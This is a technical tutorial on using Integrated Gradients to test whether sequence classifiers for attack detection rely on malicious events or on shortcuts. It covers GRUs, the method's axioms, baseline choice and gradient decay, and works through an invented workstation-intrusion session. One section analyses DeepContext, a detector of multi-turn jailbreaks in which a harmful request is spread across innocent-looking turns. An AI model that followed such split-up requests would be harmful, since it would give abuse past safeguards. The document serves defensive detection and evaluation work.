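# Using Integrated Gradients to check whether a sequence classifier relies on malicious events

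## Event sequences, detectors and the reason for the check

Computer systems keep records of what happens on them, such as who logged on, which programs ran and which machines exchanged traffic. Each item in a record is an event, which may be a log entry, a network alert or one turn of a conversation with a chatbot. A sequence classifier for attack detection takes the events in order and returns a single score for how likely the whole record is to contain an attack.

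If the attacks in a sequence classifier's training data always occurred alongside certain harmless events, the classifier can perform well by recognising those events instead of the attacks. One way to check for this is to calculate how much each event contributed to a positive score, usually with Integrated Gradients, and then measure how much of that contribution came from the events that belonged to the attack.

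An invented example will help. M. Lopez is working late, and an intruder has gained control of the same workstation, WS-17.

| Event | Machine | Account | Action | Event label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WS-17 | m.lopez | log-on | context |
| 2 | WS-17 | m.lopez | opens the mail program | context |
| 3 | WS-17 | system | nightly virus scan starts | context |
| 4 | WS-17 | m.lopez | opens a spreadsheet | context |
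| 5 | WS-17 | m.lopez | copies stored passwords out of memory | malicious |
| 6 | WS-17 | system | virus scan ends | context |
| 7 | FS-02 | admin | log-on from WS-17 | malicious |
| 8 | WS-17 | m.lopez | sends an e-mail | context |
| 9 | WS-17 | system | installs an update | context |
| 10 | WS-17 | m.lopez | log-off | context |

Each row is one event, with fields for machine, account and action. Events 5 and 7 are the malicious events, and the other eight are context events. On its own, event 7 is an ordinary log-on to a file server by an administrator. It belongs to the attack only because event 5 supplied the password. The last column holds the event labels, which the classifier never receives. The whole session has one sequence label, "attack".

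### One label for many events

Training data usually have labels only for whole sequences, partly because single events are hard to judge. Pevný and Somol (2017), in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, wanted to find infected computers from their web traffic. They considered it almost impossible, even for an experienced analyst, to tell which connections came from malware and which from the user, since malware also contacts Google to test its connection, displays advertisements and sends e-mail. So they asked people only whether a computer was infected or clean, and trained a neural network on all of its traffic over five minutes. Similarly, according to *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (2020), labels for five-minute windows are simpler to obtain than labels for single web addresses, and therefore more precise.

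Malicious events are also very rare. Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection*, describe the CERT data, a synthetic record of employees' computer use in a simulated organisation. In one version, 470 of the 135,117,169 activities are malicious, or about one in 287,000. Most of the detectors they review work on sessions or similar stretches of activity, and a session counts as malicious if it contains any malicious activity. One simulated insider carried out 31,370 activities over 316 sessions, and the 22 malicious ones fell in two of those sessions. Both sessions would be labelled malicious, but if they were of average length, nearly nine in ten of their events were harmless.

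Researchers often apply this rule even when finer labels exist. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a Blue Gene/L supercomputer log whose individual lines are labeled, but splits it into windows of 100 lines and treats a window as anomalous if it contains at least one alert.

Event labels for testing come from a few kinds of source:

- **Red-team logs.** A red team attacks its own organisation's network by agreement. Los Alamos National Laboratory released 58 days of logs, over a billion lines, with red-team activity in the first 30 days. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) treats the accompanying red-team file as precise labels for the attackers' moves between machines. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) used the red-team information for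 evaluation only, and trained without any labels.
- **Injected or simulated attacks.** In the CERT data, a program generated the insiders' behaviour from scripted scenarios, so the malicious activities are known by construction.
- **Expert annotation.** The line labels in the supercomputer log came from its system administrators, as *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022) notes, although they mark system anomalies and not attacks.

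When a label covers a whole sequence, training compares one score with that label and adjusts the network's weights to bring the score closer to it. For the Lopez session, the only feedback is the label "attack". The pattern that lowers the error could come from any of the ten events, their number or their order, and the error does not single out events 5 and 7.

### From ten events to one score

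Many sequence classifiers are recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes the events one at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each new event, encoded as a vector $e_t$, changes the previous state $h_{t-1}$ as follows:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z e_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r e_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
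$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Training sets the weights, which are the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The third line computes a proposed state $\tilde{h}_t$ from the current event and the old state, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters that proposal. The update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the proposal replaces the old state, from almost none when $z_t$ is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

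Suppose one entry of the state is 0.1 before event 5, the password copying produces a proposal of 0.8, and the update gate is 0.9. The entry becomes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73. If the end of the virus scan then produces a gate of 0.05 and a proposal of 0, the entry falls only to about 0.69, so the state still carries a trace of event 5. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works on the same principle, with three gates and a separate memory cell.

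After event 10, a final layer converts the last state into a score between 0 and 1. Every event has updated the same list of numbers, and later events have partly overwritten earlier ones, so an analyst cannot tell from the final state whether the password copying or the virus scan raised the score.

### Shortcuts and why test accuracy misses them

Suppose the red team that produced the training attacks always worked at night, when the virus scan runs, and nearly all the harmless sessions took place by day. A network can then separate the classes by the scan alone. The scan is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of what makes a session an attack. It is also an artefact, because it predicts the label only as a result of how the data were collected. Some shortcuts arise naturally instead, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

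Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Likewise, if a researcher splits the sessions at random into training and test sets, the virus scan accompanies the attacks in both, so a detector that recognizes only the scan still gets a high test score.

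In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found spurious correlations in a fifth of the 30 prominent papers they examined, and they recommend explanation methods for finding them. *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), identifies the search for spurious features as model builders' main use of these methods.

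Auditing the data is not enough to show whether a model relies on a shortcut, though. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, traced 99.5% of the attack traffic in six attack categories to one machine, yet removing the host addresses and retraining barely changed the scores. The retrained models evidently did not need that shortcut, but finding out whether the original models had used it requires examining those models.

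### Attribution, faithful and plausible

An attribution is a number that measures an input's share of the model's output. Integrated Gradients computes attributions by adding up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a network-traffic detector and maps the results back to the original traffic fields.

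Two hypothetical classifiers both give the Lopez session a score of 0.94 and the reference input a score of 0.04. Integrated Gradients distributes the difference of 0.90 among the events. For classifier A, the password copying receives 0.50, the administrator's log-on 0.25, and the eight context events 0.15 in total. For classifier B, the start and end of the virus scan receive 0.70 in total, the two malicious events 0.10 in total, and the remaining events 0.10 in total. These attributions suggest that B mostly detects the virus scan, even though it gives the same scores as A.

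That reading assumes that the attributions are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human. An explanation can have either property without the other. A security analyst would find classifier A's attributions plausible, because they highlight the events an analyst would look at. But an attribution method that favoured unusual events regardless of what the model did would produce much the same attributions.

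Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-provided labels to judge faithfulness, because such labels express what the model *should* do. Event labels are of this kind. Comparing attributions with them can be informative about the classifier if there are separate grounds for trusting the attribution method, but the comparison cannot supply those grounds. There is also no settled way to establish them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

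### A current case: DeepContext

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a GRU to conversations with language models to detect multi-turn attacks, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. A text encoder converts each turn into a vector, the GRU carries a state of 2,048 numbers from turn to turn, and a classifier scores the conversation so far. The training set contains 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them labelled malicious.

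DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84 on a test set of 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations. F1 combines the share of attacks caught (0.83) with the share of alarms that were correct (0.86). The best competing detector reached 0.67. All four authors give addresses at Highflame, which makes DeepContext. The full training set is proprietary, so most readers cannot inspect it.

The test set's benign conversations come from four datasets and its attacks from six others, so a model could in principle use a shortcut and separate the two classes perfectly by recognising only the source. Conversation length is a weaker shortcut, since the median attack has 7 turns and the median benign conversation has 4. Three of the ten datasets also contributed to the training data, although Albrethsen and colleagues kept the individual test samples out of training.

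Recognising a source is probably not difficult. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and identified which of 18 prompt datasets a sample came from with 96.6% accuracy. His attack classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random benign prompt, was 0.997 on held-out samples from familiar datasets and 0.912 when he held out each whole dataset in turn. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause this gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features he had identified changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points.

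None of this shows that DeepContext recognises sources, and Albrethsen and colleagues do not test whether it does. There is some evidence that it does not, since DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.98 on JailBreakBench, whose harmful and benign prompts have similar themes. But those prompts are single turns, so the result is only weak evidence of what the GRU does with a long conversation.

Albrethsen and colleagues also report a few false positives on complex function calling, where a model issues structured commands to other software. They suspect that the detector sometimes confuses technical complexity with malicious code injection. An attribution analysis could help test this, but they report none. They print two conversations with a risk score after each turn. In one, the score jumps from 0.074 to 0.436 when the assistant says that only representatives of "AI Village" may change its parameters.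 The talk of authority may have raised the score. The name itself may also have raised it by acting as a marker of the source, because AI Village organises a red-teaming event that supplied 17,289 training entries. A running score cannot show which explanation is right, or how much an early turn contributes to a later score.

### The check, step by step

The check needs a trained classifier, a sequence that it scores as an attack, and event labels for that sequence. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) ran a version of it outside security in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*. They trained a sound classifier without data on when sounds occurred, compared its attributions with the true times, and found that they matched far better than random baselines did. The steps for the Lopez session would be as follows.

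1. **Compute attributions.** Choose a reference input and apply Integrated Gradients to the positive score. This gives one number for every component of every event's vector.
2. **Sum them per event.** Add the components that belong to the same event, so that ten events have ten attributions.
3. **Compare with the event labels.** For classifier A, events 5 and 7 hold 0.75 of the 0.90, or 83%. For classifier B they hold 0.10, or 11%.
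4. **Compare with chance.** Two of the ten events are malicious, so attribution spread evenly would put 20% on them. In a session where eight of ten events were malicious, 83% would mean very little.
5. **Interpret the result.** The figure for A fits a classifier that relies on the malicious events, and the figure for B fits one that relies on the virus scan, in both cases only as far as the attributions are faithful. One session is also too few to settle the matter, so the comparison has to cover many labelled sequences.

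## How Integrated Gradients scores each event

The check starts from one attribution per event, so its result depends on how an analyst calculates them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to divide a network's output among its inputs. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly.

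The gradient at the actual input is a poor attribution because a network's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit for an increase that it alone produced. The same happens when a detector's attack score is already at its maximum, because slightly more evidence doesn't change the score.

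### The formula

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem of flat stretches by averaging the gradient over the whole line from the reference input to the actual one. Let $F$ be the model's output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the reference input. Input number $i$ changes by $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ between the two, and the point $s(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies on the line between them. The attribution of input $i$ is

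$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(s(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $s(\alpha)$ moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input. $\partial_i F$ is the gradient with respect to input $i$ at $s(\alpha)$, and the integral averages it over the line. Multiplying the average by $\Delta_i$ gives the attribution. For the function that levels off, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution for $x$ is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full increase in the function's output.

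A model with three inputs shows what happens when events matter in combination:

$$F = 2x_1x_2 + x_3$$

Let $x_1$ stand for the password copying in the Lopez session, $x_2$ for the administrator's log-on and $x_3$ for the virus scan, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The copying and the log-on together raise the output by 2, but neither raises it alone. The scan raises it by 1 whether or not the other events are present. All three values are 1 in the input and 0 in the reference.

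On the line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ all equal $\alpha$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $2x_2$, or $2\alpha$, which averages 1 over the line, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1. By symmetry $x_2$ also gets 1, and $x_3$ gets 1 because its gradient is always 1. The attributions sum to 3, the value of $F$ at the input.

Deleting $x_1$ alone, however, lowers $F$ from 3 to 1, so an attribution does not measure the effect of deleting an input. The three deletion effects are 2, 2 and 1. They sum to 5 because deleting either event in the pair removes their whole joint contribution, which Integrated Gradients splits between the two. An analyst who took the equal attributions to mean that the three events were equally important would underestimate how much the output depends on each malicious event.

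### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. The best known is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a short proof that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. If $g(\alpha)$ is the output at point $\alpha$ on the line, then by the chain rule its slope is the sum over all inputs of $\Delta_i$ times the gradient for input $i$. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions.

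Completeness means that the attributions sum to the whole difference in output, so we can speak of each event's share. But it holds for any reference input and any smooth path between the two endpoints, so it cannot show that the individual shares are right. Salek and Enguehard (2025) point out in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* that it also allows large positive and negative attributions to cancel. For example, attributions of 2.0 for the password copying and −1.1 for the virus scan would sum to 0.90, but so could much smaller attributions.

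Sensitivity has two parts. If the actual input and the reference differ in only one number and the outputs differ, that number must get a nonzero attribution. If the output does not depend on a number, that number's attribution must be zero, so a detector that ignores account names gives the account field exactly zero. An input that the detector uses can also get zero, because positive and negative gradients can cancel along the line from the reference to the input. The first part rarely applies to event data, where a session usually differs from its reference in hundreds of numbers. Sarpong and Commey note that completeness then guarantees only that at least one of those numbers gets a nonzero attribution when the outputs differ.

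Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. Integrated Gradients has this property because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two earlier methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack it. However, the guarantee only holds if the networks also agree at points on the line between the baseline and the input that correspond to no real session. Two detectors that agree on every recorded session could still differ at those points and so get different attributions.

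Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms, each of which identifies Integrated Gradients as the only method in a certain class that satisfies them. These results make Integrated Gradients a well-motivated way to divide a model's output among its inputs. They don't establish that an analyst can use the resulting scores to tell what a detector relies on, and impossibility results limit how far any attribution method could allow that.

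### From embeddings to events

The formula needs inputs that can change gradually, but an action is either a log-on or a log-off. Many detectors begin with an embedding layer, a table that holds a learned vector for each possible value. These vectors can change gradually, so the analyst treats the embeddings of all the events as the input $x$ and calculates an attribution for every dimension of every embedding.

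A single dimension rarely means anything to an analyst. The next step is to add up the dimensions that belong to event $t$:

$$A_t = \sum_d \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}$$

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, describe the same step for words, summing attributions over the embedding dimensions. If event 5 had a three-dimensional embedding with attributions of 0.35, −0.10 and 0.25, its total would be 0.50, as for classifier A. Keeping the signs preserves completeness, so the totals for the ten events still sum to 0.90, the difference between the classifier's output for the sequence and its output for the baseline. Adding absolute values instead would give event 5 a total of 0.70, and the ten totals would sum to more than that difference.

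Some detectors concatenate separate embeddings for the machine, account and action. Summing the attributions within each embedding gives one score per field, such as 0.03 for the machine, 0.05 for the account and 0.42 for the action. These scores help the analyst tell whether the detector is responding to password copying or to M. Lopez's account. If the network mixes the fields into one vector, the analyst has to take the gradients with respect to the separate embeddings before they are mixed.

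Prasse, Brabec and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Malware Behavior*, classify malware from network events such as file downloads or contact with a server that is unusual for the user. They group the events into five-minute intervals, which contain about 2.7 events on average. For each interval, the network averages the event embeddings and appends three numbers: the time between intervals, the bytes sent and the bytes received. Gradients at the averaged vector can only give attributions for the whole interval, so scoring each event requires gradients at the separate embeddings. In an interval with $n$ events, each embedding makes up $1/n$ of the average, so every event has the same gradient, and their attributions differ only because their embeddings do.

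### Steps and the completeness gap

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{\Delta_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \partial_i F\big(s(k/m)\big)$$

In the example with three inputs and $m = 10$, the gradients for $x_1$ are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. Their average is 1.1, or $(m+1)/m$, instead of 1. The result for $x_2$ is the same, and $x_3$ still gets exactly 1. The total is 3.2, but completeness requires 3, so the completeness gap is 0.2. The error arises because the sum uses the gradient at the far end of each step, where it is largest. With $m = 100$, the gap shrinks to 0.02. Using the gradient in the middle of each step would remove the gap in this example, but not for networks in general.

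Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend more steps if the error is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM-based translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. Recurrent detectors may need a similar number.

A small gap means that the total is accurate, but the scores for individual events can still be wrong, because errors with opposite signs cancel. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily make the explanation better. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) found this with a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Going from 50 to 250 steps cut the gap from 0.304 to 0.055, but masking the 20% of words with the highest attributions then lowered the predicted probability by 0.352, hardly more than the 0.345 with 50 steps.

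### Probability or logit

A detector's last layer usually computes a logit $z$, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Either the logit or the probability can serve as $F$. The scores of 0.94 and 0.04 in the Lopez example correspond to logits of about 2.75 and −3.18, so attributions of the logit would sum to 5.93 instead of 0.90.

The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Integrated Gradients on the probability therefore gives most of the weight to the part of the line where $p$ is near 0.5. If the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, this scales every input's score by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged. The shares can change when one event's effect depends on other events.

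Suppose that the same three events produce the logit

$$z = -5 + 10x_1x_2 + 10x_3$$

The attributions of the logit are 5, 5 and 10, so the malicious events receive half of the total. They receive only about 41% when the output is the probability. Along the line from the reference, the scan's contribution to the logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the malicious pair's in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so more of the pair's contribution comes late. The probability has already reached 0.99 at $\alpha = 0.6$, when 64% of the pair's contribution is still to come, compared with 40% of the scan's. Attributions of the probability can therefore understate an attack whose events are suspicious only together.

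This is a good reason to prefer the logit when checking for shortcuts. Sarpong and Commey use the logit as the output in their general definition, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) and *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) also apply Integrated Gradients to logits. The original examples used probabilities.

Another way to handle saturation is to discard the flat stretch. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called Left-IG, which counts only the part of the line where the output changes substantially. This is useful for finding what pushed the score over the alarm threshold, but less suitable for finding everything a detector could rely on. In the example above, the malicious pair would still produce a probability of 0.99 without the scan.

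### Choosing the reference input

Attributions explain the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference, so their meaning depends on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and conveys no signal. The score is easy to check. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for molecules, justifies an all-zero reference by reporting that all 14 of its networks predict no pattern for it. For an attack detector, the score to check is the probability, because a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which does not indicate a harmless sequence.

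However, a low score alone does not make an input a suitable baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone could alter an image slightly so that a network gives it a score of zero for some label. Attributions relative to that image could reflect the alteration instead of the actual input.

Four references are natural candidates for event data.

| Reference input | The attributions explain why the session scores higher than... | Main weakness |
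|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | a sequence of all-zero vectors | The network may never have learned what such a vector means |
| Padding token | a sequence of filler | Its meaning depends on how training handled filler |
| Average event | a sequence of identical average events | No real event is like it |
| Sampled benign sequences | a range of harmless sessions | The result depends on the sample and on how events line up |

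Sundararajan and colleagues found that the zero embedding works well for text. They think this is because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents complete unimportance. This needs checking in an event detector, where an event may have a short vector only because it was rare in training. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) also warns that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning in an embedding space.

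Padding tokens are filler that brings short sequences up to a common length. A detector that processed the filler during training has encountered it, usually at one end of a sequence. If the software skipped the padded positions, the token's vector is whatever the embedding table happened to contain. Enguehard makes a similar argument about language models and prefers the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during training. With the mask token as the reference instead of the padding token, masking the highest-scoring fifth of words lowered the predicted probability further in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For one model on short film reviews, the drop was 0.445 instead of 0.251.

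*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also uses a mask token, because its model learned to represent missing information by filling in masked words. Most recurrent detectors have no equivalent token. Their builders could create one by replacing random events with a special "unknown" event during training, but they would have to do this before the check.

Using an average event as the reference is also a problem, because the average of the vectors for log-on and log-off represents neither. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a mean state which never occurs may be a problematic reference. It also tests Integrated Gradients on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, with the mean state as the reference, and finds that all three variables appear unimportant near the centre of the system's range. Likewise, an event close to the average would get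 little attribution even if the detector depended on it. Where malicious events are as rare as in the CERT data, the average event is almost the same as the average harmless event.

Using sampled benign sessions as baselines is the most direct way to find what separates an attack from normal activity. The analyst calculates attributions relative to many benign sessions and averages them. The averaged attributions sum to the classifier's output for the session being explained minus its average output for the sample. Expected Gradients also averages over sampled baselines, but it usually samples from all of the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), a study in particle physics got more meaningful attributions by averaging over ordinary background events than by using a baseline of zeros.

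The closest parallel to attack detection is in medicine. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains classifiers that examine many small patches of a microscope slide. For a slide with a tumour, it samples the reference patches from tumour-free slides. It reports clearer results with these references than with the common alternatives.

Unlike unordered patches, each event in a sequence is compared with the reference event at the same position. If the reference is a harmless session whose fifth event is an e-mail, the attribution of event 5 measures the change from the e-mail to the password copying. If the detector treats e-mails as a sign of normal use, this attribution may partly reflect the loss of the e-mail. Averaging over many sessions reduces the influence of any single comparison, but each attribution still includes the effect of losing the harmless events that usually occur at that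 position.

No reference is clearly best, so calculating the overlap with at least two is sensible. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which analyses recordings of brain activity, uses both zeros and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zeros represent a complete absence of signal, while the noise keeps the general statistics but removes the patterns over time. For event data, a sequence of real events drawn at random would serve the same purpose as the noise. If the overlap changes greatly with the reference, it is weak evidence about the detector.

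### Inputs that equal their reference value

Any input that has the same value in the reference receives an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it, because the factor $\Delta_i$ in the formula is zero. Sarpong and Commey demonstrate this with a product of two inputs, and the same happens in the earlier example. If the reference is $(1, 0, 0)$ instead of all zeros, the attributions of $F = 2x_1x_2 + x_3$ become 0, 2 and 1. The password copying receives zero, although deleting it would still lower $F$ by 2.

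Salek and Enguehard show the same effect in a photograph of black jets. With a black image as the reference, Integrated Gradients scored the jets as unimportant, although they were the objects the network was classifying. In Prasse and colleagues' data, a reference that replaced the events but kept the byte counts would give the byte counts a score of zero. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored traffic volume.

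A detector might raise its score because an event is missing, such as when a session ends without a log-off. With a padding reference, the empty positions after the last event are the same in the input and the reference, so Integrated Gradients gives them zero attribution. The attributions of the events that did occur then include the effect of the missing log-off.

### The line between reference and input

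With an all-zero reference, the midpoint of the line is a session in which every event has half its usual vector. No real event has such a vector, and the network never trained on one, yet the method computes almost all of its gradients at points like this. Sanyal and Ren measured this problem in a sentiment classifier as the average distance from points on the line to the nearest real word. The distance was 0.344, compared with about 0.23 for the paths they propose.

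Gradients at such points can distort the result. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that in large language models the gradients near the reference are large and dominate the integral. In its example, words early in the text received too much attribution, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". This evidence is limited because the comparison promotes a competing method and a GRU may behave differently. A similar bias towards early events would still affect the overlap.

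Changing the path is one possible remedy. Sanyal and Ren move from word to neighbouring word and adjust each one so that every dimension changes in a single direction. This discretised path gave better results than the straight line in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead starts with evenly spaced points on the line and looks for real words near each. For event data, either approach may have too few neighbours. Prasse and colleagues had only 216 distinct network events, so the nearest event to a point on the line could be quite unrelated to the one being examined.

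The advantage of the discretised path also seems to depend on the reference. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token instead of the padding token as the reference, and the straight line then did better in all nine combinations when he masked the top words. It may be more useful to improve the reference before changing the path.

Other variants adapt the path to the model or the data. Kumari and colleagues describe Guided Integrated Gradients as moving the inputs with the smallest gradients first. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that follows a curve through regions where real data lie. Salek and Enguehard choose a path that avoids steep gradients, after finding that the straight line gave inconsistent attributions to points that a simple classifier treated alike. They also want the absolute attributions to sum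 to the absolute change in output, which would rule out cancellation. That requirement is too strict in general. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs 1 and both references 0, every path gives attributions of 1 and −1, although the output does not change. Attributions can also cancel in a detector when one event raises the score and another lowers it.

Enguehard's sequential version changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so the interpolated text stays close to the original. Before rescaling, a word's total equals the change in output from replacing that word alone. In the example with three inputs, the totals would be 2, 2 and 1, the same as the deletion effects, so they no longer sum to $F$. The method is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. For 2,000 long film reviews, it took about five days on a machine with one graphics card.

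An analyst who needs only one score per event can skip the integration, because the difference between the detector's outputs with and without the event replaced equals the total that integration would give. Integration is needed only to divide that total among the event's fields.

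## What recurrence does to the attributions of early and late events

An early event can affect a recurrent network's output only through the hidden state, which every later event changes. The gradient for the early event therefore has to pass back through all of those changes. If $F$ is the output and $T$ the number of events, the chain rule gives the gradient for the encoded event $e_t$ as

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}$$

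Each factor of the form $\partial h_{i}/\partial h_{i-1}$ measures how strongly one state depends on the state before it. The gradient for the password copying in the Lopez session has five such factors, one for each of events 6 to 10, while the gradient for the log-off at event 10 has none. If the factors are mostly smaller than 1, their product shrinks with every event that follows. The attribution usually shrinks too, because Integrated Gradients averages gradients of this form.

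### A linear example

In the simplest case, the state is a single number and the factor is fixed:

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

If the output is the last state, $h_T$, the last event has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and an event 20 steps before the end $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012. That early event would have to be about 87 times as large as the last one to contribute as much. The weight depends heavily on the factor. After 20 steps, a factor of 0.95 leaves a weight of about 0.36, while a factor of 0.5 leaves about one in a million.

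With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns event $t$ an attribution of exactly $0.8^{T-t}x_t$. Setting $x_t$ to zero lowers the output by the same amount, so the small attributions of early events are faithful.

A GRU has no fixed factor. Its update keeps a share $1 - z_t$ of the old state, so an update gate of 0.2 at every step gives a direct factor of 0.8, as in the linear example. The old state also affects the gates and the proposed state, which adds terms to the derivative. Because the gates respond to the events, a GRU can keep one entry of its state almost unchanged for many steps and overwrite another in a single step. How fast attributions decay therefore depends on what the network has learned.

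In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the memory cell survives each step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive an approximate factor for one step, where $o_t$ is the output gate and $c_t$ the memory cell:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

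The paper concludes that the gradients of early events fade and eventually disappear, but its formula applies the output gate at every step. On the direct path through the memory cell, the gate applies only once, at the end, so the formula overstates the decay on that path.

### Lost events and saturated gates

A network can depend heavily on an early event and still have a gradient near zero for it. This happens when the event switches a gate that then saturates, meaning that its value is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the input hardly move it. Suppose the password copying, $x$, switches such a gate, and the network carries the gate's value to the end as its output:

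$$F = \sigma\big(200\,(x - 0.55)\big)$$

The output is almost 0 without the event ($x = 0$) and almost 1 with it ($x = 1$). The gradient is almost 0 at both points, so a plain gradient does not show that the output depends entirely on this event.

Integrated Gradients should give the event an attribution of 1, because the gradient is very large around $x = 0.55$. But with 10 evenly spaced points, none falls close enough to 0.55, and the computed attribution is 0.002. With 100 points it is 1.00. The completeness gap reveals the error here, so it is worth checking before concluding that early events no longer affect a network's output. Comparing the outputs with and without the event is a more direct test.

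Ismail and colleagues found low gradients both where an LSTM had failed to learn an early signal and where it was clearly using one. They generated series of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, then added 1 to a known block of values in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They measured how well the gradients matched the data using weighted Jaccard similarity, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They also tested an LSTM with "input-cell attention", which feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step, giving early inputs a shorter gradient path.

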